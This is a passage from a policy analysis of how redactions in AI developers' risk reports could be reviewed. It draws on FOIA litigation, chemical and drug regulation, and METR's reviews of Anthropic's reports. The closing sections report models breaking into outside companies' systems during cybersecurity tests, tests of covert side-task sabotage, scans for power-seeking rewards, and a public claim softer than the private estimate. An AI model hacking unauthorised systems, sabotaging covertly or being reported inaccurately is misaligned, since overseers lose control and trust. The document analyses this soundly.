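The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If an inspector finds nothing wrong with 60 redactions, the error rate is probably no higher than about 5 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes 300 clean redactions. Ten clean redactions would leave it at about 26 percent (the approximation gives 30), which is too high to rule out the rate that the D.C. Circuit found unacceptable.

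The formula does not apply to Bonner's 63 documents, because he chose them himself, or to Bass's 28, which he chose to represent legal issues. The formula also shows why courts can accept samples that are a small fraction of a file. The Department of Justice cites a case in which a court approved a sample of every hundredth document out of roughly 20,000. If that selection was as good as random and all of the about 200 sampled documents were clean, the bound would be near 1.5 percent.

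Courts have rejected sampling for smaller sets, including one of 173 pages and another of about 200 documents. A risk report with five redactions is far smaller, so an inspector can read all five. Even if a report had a hundred redactions and only one hid the weakest step in the argument, a random sample of 60 would have a 40 percent chance of missing it. An inspector should read every redaction that the developer marks as material and sample the others only to check whether the developer classified them correctly. Sampling would be more useful for the logs and transcripts behind a report, which may run to many thousands of pages.

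### How often judges inspect

There are few solid figures on how often judges inspect documents or how often inspection changes the result. The Senate committee that worked on the 1974 amendments thought judges would "ordinarily be obliged" to read classified material before ruling on it. Six years later, in *Allen*, the D.C. Circuit observed that courts were reluctant to do so even when the documents were few and short. Some judges read them only after the requester had paid for an appeal. The court attributed the reluctance largely to unease about intruding on the executive branch.

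Inspection does not always favour the requester. According to the Department of Justice, the judge in *Mobley v. Department of Justice* (2012) read the documents and upheld the national security redactions. Reversal rates would not be enough to establish how much inspection matters, because a judge can rule against an agency without reading the withheld documents.

Agencies also tend to release material when someone is about to examine their claims. The CIA gave Allen parts of his document after he appealed, the State Department released Bonner's 19 documents while preparing to defend them, and the Defense Department released its press transcript after Bass selected it. A count of rulings would not include these releases. The D.C. Circuit was wary of them because an agency might drop its weakest claims to make the rest look honest.

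### Who could inspect an AI developer's redactions

Outside FOIA, some other public body would have to review the redactions. It would need access to the full text, enough expertise to understand it, and the power to order its release.

A court hearing an enforcement suit under SB 53 could probably get the redacted text through the usual exchange of evidence, and the judge could read it privately and appoint a master. But the state Attorney General would have to sue first, and the judge might be unable to order publication because the statute provides only for fines. Lawsuits also take years, and a ruling on a model the company has already withdrawn would mainly deter bad redactions in future reports.

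A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). A suit like this could bring internal safety documents into court. But an attorney general is a party to the case rather than a neutral reader, and the judge may seal the documents the company hands over. A settlement that required the company to publish a passage might be the quickest way to make it public.

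A regulator that routinely receives full reports would not have to wait for a lawsuit. The EU's AI Office already receives them routinely, though it has no duty to rule on redactions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a federal official 30 days to decide some challenges, much less time than any of the FOIA cases above took.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has no special authority over AI, but it can compel companies to produce documents. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reported the FTC's investigation of AI labs on 30 September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi reported that the demands covered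 documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The demands give the FTC better access than the members of Congress had, since they could only write letters to Anthropic. FTC staff could compare a company's internal documents with its marketing to check whether its public claims matched what it knew. They could also compare a risk report with its redacted passages, if the demands cover those passages.

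But the FTC is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, not whether their redactions were justified. A marked redaction tells readers that something is missing, so it may not deceive anyone even if it was unjustified. An unmarked omission is a more natural target. The FTC Act also generally requires the agency to keep documents it obtains through these demands confidential, although it can use them in a lawsuit. The public might therefore learn little unless the FTC sued or published its findings. The FTC's independence is also in question because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is setting policy for the same companies.

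| Inspector | Access to the full text | Expertise | Power to order release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA judge, for comparison | Can order the agency to produce it | General, with a master if needed | Yes |
| Court in an SB 53 suit | Through evidence, once the Attorney General sues | General, with a master if needed | Doubtful, as the statute provides only for fines |
| State attorney general | Mainly by suing | Legal | None directly; could negotiate release |
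| EU AI Office | Receives full model reports | Specialist | No stated duty to review redactions |
| Under Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act, July text) | Could read full verification reports | Would depend on the new office's staff | Could rule a redaction improper; the remedy is unclear |
| FTC | Can compel production | Consumer protection | None directly; could sue or settle |

No body that could act on AI redactions today combines all three, but they could divide the work as Oberdorfer and Bass did. A regulator or court could keep a few cleared specialists in AI and biosecurity on call. A specialist would read the redactions in each new risk report within weeks and set out the best arguments for and against each redaction, and the regulator or judge would decide. Private evaluators already have much of the necessary expertise, but they cannot order a developer to publish anything.

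## How often redactions turn out to be excessive

To measure over-withholding directly, an independent reader would have to read the text behind a random sample of redactions and decide how many the rules allowed. This rarely happens because it takes time, expertise and often a security clearance. Most available figures measure something easier to count, such as how often agencies release complete records or lose in court. Several can be mistaken for error rates, and the best known of these is the government's 90 percent success rate in FOIA lawsuits.

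### What agencies release

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, federal agencies decided 824,767 requests by applying FOIA's exemptions. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), they released everything in 18.9 percent of them, released part in 74.8 percent and refused the remaining 6.3 percent outright. They closed almost as many requests on other grounds, most often because they found no records.

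The share of FOIA requests that led to full release fell from 38 percent in 2010 to 12 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. The Justice Department's figure for 2025 is 9.5 percent, with requests that agencies closed on other grounds included in the total.

A change in the release rate does not prove that agencies are breaking the law more or less often. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long followed government secrecy, made this point when Attorney General Eric Holder cited an increase in disclosures as evidence that his department had become more open. The rate depends heavily on what people ask for. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests in 2025, many of them for immigration files. These files often name officials and other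 private individuals, and deleting even one name makes a release count as partial.

The government-wide totals are an especially poor guide to the kinds of redactions AI developers make. Two privacy exemptions accounted for 61 percent of the exemptions agencies cited in 2025, and the exemption for law enforcement techniques accounted for another 23 percent. National security accounted for 0.2 percent and confidential business information for 0.7 percent, so the totals would hardly change even if agencies were wrong about most of their commercial redactions.

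### Appeals inside the agency

A requester who is unhappy with a decision normally has to appeal to the agency before suing. The Associated Press' *US sets new record for censoring, withholding gov't files* reports that in fiscal year 2017, agencies reversed themselves in more than one in three appeals and acknowledged that they had been wrong to withhold pages. But requesters appealed only 14,713 times, about 4.3 percent of the cases in which an agency had found records and withheld some.

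If a third of the appeals succeeded, then appeals found errors in about 1.4 percent of the decisions to withhold something and confirmed about 2.9 percent. Nobody re-examined the other 95.7 percent, so the true share of bad decisions could be anywhere from 1.4 percent to about 97 percent.

People presumably appeal when they have some reason to think the agency was wrong, so the error rate among decisions that nobody appealed is probably lower than a third. But it is unlikely to be close to zero, because many requesters give up for lack of time or legal help, and others have no reason to complain when a passage is well hidden. In 2025 requesters filed about 32,000 appeals, which was 59 percent more than the year before but still only about 5 percent of the number of decisions to withhold something.

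Other counts of successful appeals vary considerably. An earlier Associated Press analysis, which PBS published during the Obama administration, found that agencies admitted mistakes in nearly one in three challenged cases. In 2007, agencies granted only 13 percent of appeals at least partly and 3 percent in full, according to the Coalition of Journalists for Open Government (2008).

Some of the variation may come from how people calculate the rate. In fiscal year 2024 the Department of Justice upheld 1,291 of its own decisions on appeal, reversed or sent back 437 completely and another 76 in part, and closed 673 appeals for other reasons, such as late filing. Requesters got at least a partial win in 21 percent of all these appeals, or 28 percent excluding those closed for other reasons. Some wins may not involve redactions, because requesters also appeal over fees and poor searches. When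 the appeal leads to a new search, that search may find nothing.

### Why the government usually wins in court

Paul Verkuil published the most cited study of FOIA lawsuits in 2002. As *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) describes, he compared how often courts upheld agencies under different standards of review. He expected judges to uphold an agency 40 to 50 percent of the time when the law told them to decide the question afresh, as FOIA does. They upheld agencies' FOIA decisions 90 percent of the time, about what he had predicted for the most deferential standard. Excluding national security cases only lowered the rate to 89 percent.

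The government wins only 60 to 70 percent of non-FOIA lawsuits against agencies, according to Brinkerhoff and Listwa's *Deference Conservation*, even though the law generally gives agencies more latitude in those cases than it does under FOIA. Requesters do worst when the government claims that a record is classified. Perlin reports that Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg examined 163 trial court rulings on such claims in Washington from 1974 to 2012 and found that the requester won fully or partly in six.

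This evidence would prove that agencies redact accurately only if judges tested the redactions properly and the cases they decided were typical of the rest.

Perlin examined how closely judges test agencies' explanations for withholding information by grading the sworn statements and indexes filed in national security cases and comparing the grades with the outcomes. When the government's papers were substandard, courts still upheld its claims 76.2 percent of the time. The quality of the papers had no statistically significant effect on who won. If judges were weighing the explanations, agencies with weak ones should have lost noticeably more often.

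An agency can write a poor explanation for a genuine secret, so the 76.2 percent is not a rate of over-withholding. Perlin's study may have missed a modest effect, so it does not establish that quality never matters. Still, it gives good reason to treat a government victory as weak evidence that the redaction was justified.

Kwoka (2013), in *Deferring to Secrecy*, blames procedure more than open deference to officials. She argues that courts have developed practices, unique to FOIA cases, that favour the government in every such lawsuit. Brinkerhoff and Listwa describe several of these practices. Requesters usually cannot question officials or demand internal documents, and a court will often let an agency that files an inadequate explanation try again. An agency that succeeds only on its third attempt may appear in the statistics as having won. Judges have also rejected evidence from an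 ambassador who had created the records and, in another case, from a senator who had read the information as a member of the Foreign Relations Committee.

### The cases that never reach a ruling

Lawsuits are also a tiny and unusual fraction of requests. In fiscal year 2017, agencies processed 823,222 requests and requesters filed 651 suits.

A theory by the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein predicts that people will settle disputes with an obvious winner and fight only the close ones. Each side should then win about half the cases that reach judgment, however often agencies redact improperly. But the theory assumes that both sides have similar amounts at stake, and in FOIA cases they often do not. An agency that loses a ruling may have to follow it in thousands of later requests, so it has a strong reason to release the text when its case is weak and to fight when its case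 is strong.

Suppose requesters sue over 100 redactions, of which 40 are unjustified. In 35 of those 40 cases, the agency sees that it will probably lose and releases the text before the judge rules. Of the 65 remaining cases, 60 involve proper redactions. Even if the judge decides every case correctly, the government wins 60 out of 65, or 92 percent, although 40 percent of the original 100 redactions were excessive.

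Perlin doubts that selection of this kind explains much in national security cases. She estimates that the National Security Agency gives way on about 0.2 percent of its classified withholdings after an internal appeal, the CIA on 0.7 percent and the FBI on almost none. This argument is weaker than it looks, because she calculated each rate by multiplying the share of withholdings that were appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded. If few people appealed, the rate would be tiny even if most appeals succeeded. The FBI's rate is near zero because it recorded no appeals in five years. That is probably because a central Justice Department office decides appeals for the whole department. Perlin also acknowledges that she had no data on cases settled after a suit began, which is when selection occurs in the invented example.

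Some redactions have turned out to be excessive. According to Perlin, the material that the Defense Department released after the special master's review in the Iran rescue case included the text of an Associated Press news report. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rare victories in recent FOIA cases raise questions about judicial deference* describes a suit in which the FBI released documents partway through and called the releases discretionary. The requester, Lardner, argued that they revealed an error rate of 76 percent, and the court agreed.

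Agencies sometimes release records after a lawsuit because they had not yet processed the request, not because they changed their minds about a redaction. FOIA Advisor, a news site, describes a March 2026 ruling in a case where the Interior Department had produced nothing on nine requests until the requester sued. The judge held that the suit had prompted the release and awarded legal fees. In another case, a trial judge found that the Grand Canyon Trust had not shown that its suit caused the agencies to change their position. The D.C. Circuit (2020) held that appeals courts should overturn such a finding only for clear error. Late releases include some of the clearest examples of over-withholding, but counting every one as an admission of it would overstate how often it happens.

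### Audits of classified documents

Auditors with security clearances can read the hidden text, so their figures should be better than those from appeals or lawsuits. In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress required the inspectors general of agencies that classify information to each carry out two such audits. Their joint council, CIGIE (2019), summarised the work of 13 of them. Five found instances of over-classification at their agencies in 2013, and three still found some in 2016.

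This is a count of inspectors who found at least one example, so it does not measure how many documents were wrong. Under the inspectors' definition, an official over-classifies information either by treating unclassified material as classified or by giving classified material too high a level. Only the first mistake hides anything the public might otherwise see, because a document marked Top Secret when it should be Secret would be hidden at either level.

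The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013) is fairly reassuring. It examined a small sample of the department's classified documents from 2012 and found no sign of widespread misclassification, though several documents contained unclassified information marked as classified. Marking errors were a bigger problem, and the audit found 357 of them in 141 documents, according to Courthouse News.

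The Defense Department's results sound much worse, but the faults were mostly procedural, such as a missing citation of the official's authority. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) reported discrepancies in 70 percent of the documents its staff reviewed and errors in every email. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the report superficial because it examined how officials classified information and largely ignored what they classified and why. Whether a document is marked correctly doesn't show whether its contents need to be secret. An auditor of AI risk reports could make the same mistake by checking that each redaction came with a reason but not whether the reason was good.

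Even the number of classification decisions is uncertain. Ten of the 13 inspectors general found problems with their agencies' statistics in 2013, and seven did in 2016. The State Department's estimates left out classified documents created in the Office of the Secretary, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Without a reliable total, nobody can calculate an error rate from the handful of known mistakes.

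A few audits have judged the substance of classification decisions. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, questioned some of the Defense Department's decisions to classify documents. An audit that same year by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, came closest to the direct measurement described at the start of this section. Agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives because they believed the records still contained secrets. The office read a sample and concluded that 24 percent clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12 percent were questionable.

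An error rate of a quarter to a third is high, given that officials had deliberately singled out these records. But the rate does not apply to classified documents in general, because many of these records were decades old and all had been open to the public, which made them unusually poor candidates for secrecy.

### The same document, redacted twice

Agencies sometimes release the same document to two requesters with different redactions. Comparing the releases shows what one official thought was secret. If the newer release redacts a passage that the older one disclosed, the redaction is hard to defend because the information was already public. A passage redacted only in the older release is weaker evidence of excessive redaction, since information can become less sensitive over time.

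The National Security Archive has collected such pairs for years. One is a 1975 Defense Intelligence Agency profile of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The government released it in full in 1999, then released a copy a few years later with personal details removed, including that he drank scotch and pisco sours. Defense secretaries published the number of American strategic missiles during the Cold War, but reviewers in the 2000s blacked out those totals in old documents. The CIA made the same kind of error in the Stonehill case, when it withheld nineteen documents that were already public.

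The Archive picks its examples because they are absurd, so they cannot show how common such errors are. They do show that two trained reviewers can apply the same rule to the same page and disagree. To measure how often this happens, an agency could give the same hundred pages to two reviewers working independently and count the passages on which they differ. At least one reviewer must be wrong about each such passage, unless the rule is vague enough to allow both answers. AI developers could run this test on a draft risk report in a day or two.

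### Medicines

Officials who redact government records rarely stand to make money from the deletions, unlike companies that redact risk reports. Company filings with regulators are a closer comparison, and three regulators have handled redactions in these filings in very different ways.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes many of the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, a company that wants to hide commercial information must propose each redaction before publication and explain how disclosure would harm its legitimate economic interests. The agency accepts or rejects the proposal, and a company that disagrees can ask an EU court to stop publication. Separate rules cover patients' personal data.

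The agency published the first reports in October 2016. In its review of the first year, the agency said it had rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Only about 0.01 percent of the roughly 1.3 million published pages contained a commercial redaction.

This impressive result partly reflects the type of document. The policy covers clinical reports but not the manufacturing sections of an application, which contain many of drug companies' most valuable secrets. The rejections may also exaggerate how often companies would over-redact without review, because a company that expects an agency to reject some of its proposed redactions loses little by proposing too many.

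*Redactions in protocols for drug trials* (2018), a small study by Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche, examined protocols, the plans for clinical trials, that Danish research ethics committees had approved and drug companies had redacted. The deletions were concentrated in the sections on how the companies would analyse the data, define the outcomes and record side effects, where biased trials usually go wrong. What the companies removed varied widely, even between protocols from the same company. The researchers could not identify a legitimate reason for the deletions. Gøtzsche is a fierce critic of the industry, and a company might see competitive value where he sees none. But the inconsistency within single companies is difficult to explain if each was protecting a definite set of secrets.

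### Chemicals

American regulators checked few of chemical companies' confidentiality claims in one period and many in another. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and it can claim parts of the notice as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 percent of these notices contained such a claim. The EPA only had enough staff to challenge about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.

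That last fact is probably the clearest sign of over-withholding in any of these systems, because the companies gave up their claims without waiting for a ruling. It does not show that nearly all the unchallenged claims were baseless, since the EPA presumably challenged the ones that looked worst, and a company might abandon a valid claim that was not worth a dispute. But a company risked little by making a weak claim, because it was so unlikely that anyone would question it.

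Congress changed the rules in 2016. A company now has to justify most confidentiality claims when it makes them and certify that its statements are true. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, along with at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

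The reform had little visible effect on the share of chemicals whose identities were secret. Before it, the EPA's inventory listed roughly 84,000 chemicals and kept the identities of about 17,000 secret, or 20 percent. The EPA then asked companies which chemicals they still made or imported and whether they still wanted to keep the names confidential. By February 2019 it had a list of 40,655 active chemicals, of which 32,898 had public identities and the other 19 percent were still secret.

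Those two percentages cover different groups of chemicals, because the older list included thousands that nobody made any more. The EPA had also not yet reviewed many of the old claims in 2019, so the figure reflects the claims companies still made, not the claims that survived review. Still, most companies did not drop their claims when they had to repeat them. The earlier challenges suggest that specific questions from a sceptical official have more effect.

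### Contracts filed with the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has moved in the opposite direction. Public companies must file their important contracts with it, and investors can read them online. Until 2019, a company that wanted to hide a term such as a price had to apply for temporary permission, give SEC staff the complete contract and explain why disclosure would harm the company.

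Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts without first applying to the SEC. They must mark each deletion, and SEC staff can ask for the full text afterwards. A company may hide a term only if it is not material, meaning that a reasonable investor would not consider it important. At first, the company also had to believe that disclosure would probably cause competitive harm. The SEC later loosened this second condition, so that the company only has to treat that kind of information as private, after the Supreme Court made a similar change to FOIA in *Argus Leader*.

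The best-known studies date from the period when companies needed advance permission to redact. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that close to 40 percent of companies redacted something from their filings when they first sold shares to the public, and that these companies had to sell their shares at a larger discount. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that the shares of companies that redacted contracts were more costly to trade, as one would expect if some investors feared that others knew more.

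So advance review did not make redaction rare, but the redactions may have been justified if the companies were hiding real secrets. Investors minded the missing text, but they might mind a justified deletion as much as an unjustified one. The share discount could have discouraged some companies from redacting more. AI developers face less of this pressure, since most readers of a risk report are not deciding what to pay for the company's shares.

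The 2019 change also made over-redaction harder to measure. When companies had to apply to redact information, the SEC could count how many applications its staff refused or cut back. Most companies no longer apply, so refusals can no longer be used to measure how often companies redact too much, and outsiders cannot infer from the lack of refusals that companies are redacting only what they should.

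### Which safeguards seem to work

The systems differ mainly in when a company or agency has to give its reasons and in who reads the hidden text.

| System | When reasons are due | Who checks | Does secrecy expire? | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA | In detail, usually only after a lawsuit | The agency on appeal; a judge in a few hundred cases a year | Mainly for classified records | More than a third of appeals succeeded in 2017; the government won about 90 percent of court rulings |
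| EU medicines policy | Before publication | The regulator, for every commercial redaction | No fixed date | Regulator rejected most proposals in the first year |
| US chemicals before 2016 | Mostly if challenged | The EPA, about 14 claims a year | No | Companies withdrew nearly all challenged claims |
| US chemicals since 2016 | With most claims | The EPA, for most chemical identities and a quarter of other claims | After 10 years, unless renewed | 19 percent of active chemicals still had secret names in 2019 |
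| SEC contracts before 2019 | With the application | SEC staff | Yes | Close to 40 percent of newly listed companies redacted something |
| SEC contracts since 2019 | If staff ask | SEC staff, afterwards | No | Few applications, so no useful refusal rate |

The evidence is strongest for review by someone who can reject a redaction. Many claims failed when the European regulator examined them, when the EPA challenged them and when agencies reconsidered them on appeal. These institutions have different rules, so a shared quirk is unlikely to explain the pattern. The main weakness of this evidence is that the challenged claims were often the most doubtful ones. The European policy avoids this problem because the regulator reviews every commercial redaction, but companies may have requested more redactions than they expected to get.

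Requiring a written justification in advance seems to do less by itself. Agencies write boilerplate, and Perlin found that they seldom lost a case because of poor explanations. The European companies also had to justify their redactions in advance, and the regulator still rejected most of them. But a justification gives the reviewer a specific claim to reject. Without it, the regulator would have had to guess why each passage mattered.

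Checking a sample takes less work than checking every claim, and in principle it should deter bad claims if nobody can predict which ones the reviewer will pick. The EPA's one-quarter sample is large enough for this. If a company makes ten unjustified claims, a random sample of that size has only about a 6 percent chance of missing them all (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). But the company will be deterred only if it loses something when the EPA catches it. If the worst outcome is that the information becomes public, the company ends up no worse off than if it had never made the claim.

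That is an argument for penalties, but these systems offer almost no evidence about whether penalties work, because officials hardly ever impose them. None of the 13 inspectors general reported that an agency had punished anyone for classifying something improperly, and none found an agency that had rewarded anyone for classifying correctly. But an official who releases a real secret may lose a clearance or a job. Given these incentives, cautious officials will over-classify even if they are honest.

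Expiry dates are useful for redacted information that loses its sensitivity, such as a weakness that a company has since repaired. But a redaction that was wrong from the beginning stays in place until it expires. Ten years is reasonable for a chemical that may stay on the market for decades, but far too long for an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

None of this proves that one feature causes less over-withholding than another. The chemical law comes closest to an experiment because the same agency dealt with the same industry before and after, but Congress introduced justification, review and expiry together. The SEC's change was simpler, since it mainly removed the need for advance permission. A researcher could compare contracts from just before and just after April 2019, but redactions would probably increase even if companies were honest, because redacting had become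 easier. The researcher would have to read the hidden terms to learn whether the extra redactions were improper.

A regulator could get much better evidence from AI risk reports with little extra effort. It could review every redaction in some randomly chosen reports and only a sample in the others, then have an independent reader grade the redactions in both groups. With only a few developers and a few reports a year, it would take several years to detect anything but a large difference between the groups. In the meantime, the EPA's experience gives some reason to be suspicious of any developer whose redactions nobody has ever challenged.

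## Reviewers who read the unredacted risk report

METR has been reading the redacted text in Anthropic's reports since 2025 and has mostly approved of the redactions. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the full August 2026 report, and Anthropic asked one of its own models to compare a draft with internal records. These readers can recognise an unjustified redaction because they can see the text behind it, but it is much harder for them to find out what Anthropic left out of the full report.

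### What Anthropic asks a reviewer

Under section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives an external reviewer a private version of the risk report. It may cut text from this version only to obey a legal prohibition or preserve a legal right, and not because the text is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer publishes an assessment of the report's evidence and reasoning, which also answers four questions about the redactions:

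1. What are their general nature and scope?
2. Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic has given publicly?
3. Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Are any of them material to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The question about balance restores the comparison of harm and benefit that Anthropic dropped from its own redaction rules. In *Seife*, the court refused to weigh commercial harm against public health, but a reviewer can say that a passage is a genuine trade secret and that Anthropic should publish it anyway. The question about reasons is less useful, because Anthropic promises only a brief, often very general justification, and a reviewer can easily agree that a passage about training methods is intellectual property.

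The materiality question covers only redactions that matter to the reviewer's disagreements, so it leaves out redacted text that persuaded the reviewer to agree. If the public argument is weak but a redacted test result makes it convincing, readers need to know that the reviewer's approval depends on that result. A reviewer who answered the question literally would not have to tell them.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have reasons to be candid. The company may split a report between several reviewers as long as at least one outside reviewer reads each section. A biosecurity specialist could then read the part on weapons, but reviewers who read different sections could miss a problem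 that shows up only when the sections are read together.

### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic has to complete a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if progress accelerates dramatically, to about double the expected rate, and the acceleration is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to even faster progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 81 times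 (9 × 9).

A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with Anthropic. The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) can make this judgement, apparently without the agreement of the others.

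If a report meets only one condition, Anthropic does not have to show the unredacted version to anyone outside the company. This is reasonable for a nearly complete report on a very capable model, since readers can judge most of the evidence themselves. It is less reasonable for a heavily redacted report on a model that Anthropic places just below the threshold. The evidence for that placement includes measurements of how fast its research is moving, which are among the things it most wants to hide from rivals, so an outsider who suspected a review was due would have trouble proving it.

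Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a report, even if the two conditions don't hold. It receives the underlying report and staff feedback on it, so it may know about doubts that the public does not. The Trust can also ask for a private review, which would do little for readers. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested any review when the August report came out. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, all of which seem to have been voluntary.

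### Whether the redactions were justified

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) tried out the four questions before Anthropic put them in its policy. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts before publication and asked it to comment on the planned redactions. These were relatively small and concerned how the company filters training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every deletion where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the redactions did not affect the rest of the text. METR also agreed that the deleted text fitted Anthropic's stated reasons and found the redactions justified on balance.

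Some of the redacted text did matter to METR's conclusions. It explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Claude Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, which the report also covered. METR recommended a public summary, and Anthropic added a thin one. It says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but it omits the estimate itself. METR thought the omission was appropriate, but a range might have let readers check METR's inference.

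That hidden evidence helped persuade METR to agree with Anthropic, but METR's main disagreement was over a separate issue, whether the model could act on bad motives without reasoning about them in writing. METR could therefore have answered the materiality question literally and reported that no redaction was material. It gave a more helpful answer by identifying the redacted evidence that supported its agreement.

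In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security.

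The first mistake hardly matters under Anthropic's policy, because the policy's intellectual property ground for redaction also covers "other confidential business information". It could matter a lot in a document covered by SB 53, which allows a developer to redact trade secrets but not information that is merely commercially sensitive. Readers of the redacted report could not have found the mistake, because they could see little besides the label.

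METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it also thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. FOIA's segregability rule exists for this situation. METR does not identify the passage in its discussion of the redactions, so readers cannot press Anthropic to release that part.

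METR was much more satisfied with the redactions it reviewed than the European Medicines Agency, which rejected most of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed in its first year. Perhaps Anthropic was more careful because it knew that METR would read the text. The drug companies also expected to bargain with a regulator, so they had a reason to ask for too much. METR may also be more lenient, and it can only make recommendations. Five redactions in one report and a small number in another are too few to tell which explanation is right.

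### Information in neither version

The March review also drew on information that was not in the report. METR had sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers changed several of METR's opinions. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. A basic check by staff suggested that those environments were no more worrying than the rest. This and other new information led METR to downgrade its concern about the scan from significant to minor.

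Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model's true performance was probably lower than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but it also made METR think uncaught errors in the report's other experiments were slightly more likely.

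Nothing in the report marked these facts as missing, so they count as omissions. The public knows about them because METR mentioned them. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in the report, and the policy's four questions do not require it to. Reviewers could also be asked whether they learned anything privately that belonged in the report, which they could answer without revealing any secrets.

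An unredacted section can have worse problems than a redacted one. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about the risk that its models would automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to judge, but concluded that the evidence presented did not adequately support Anthropic's verdict of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results.

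METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's verdict if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also drew on unpublished material, some of it from the March review. Someone who read only that METR agreed would get far too favourable an impression of the report.

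A reviewer can look for omissions by asking the company to confirm facts that its argument depends on. METR did this in 2025 with what it calls an assurance checklist. It published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. Direct questions are useful because staff may have to investigate before they can answer. If a reviewer had asked in February 2026 whether the biological weapons filters were running on every platform, someone at Anthropic might have checked the human feedback platforms and found the fault two months earlier.

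Just preparing documents for a reviewer can have the same effect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search missed some transcripts of tests in which the model also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and a scan of them revealed a fourth incident, from January.

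### A public sentence more certain than the private one

The August 2026 report contains the clearest known difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewer. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which Brinsa (2026) quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still considered an overall figure above 2 "plausible".

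The public sentence fairly states Anthropic's best guess but leaves out how close the guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

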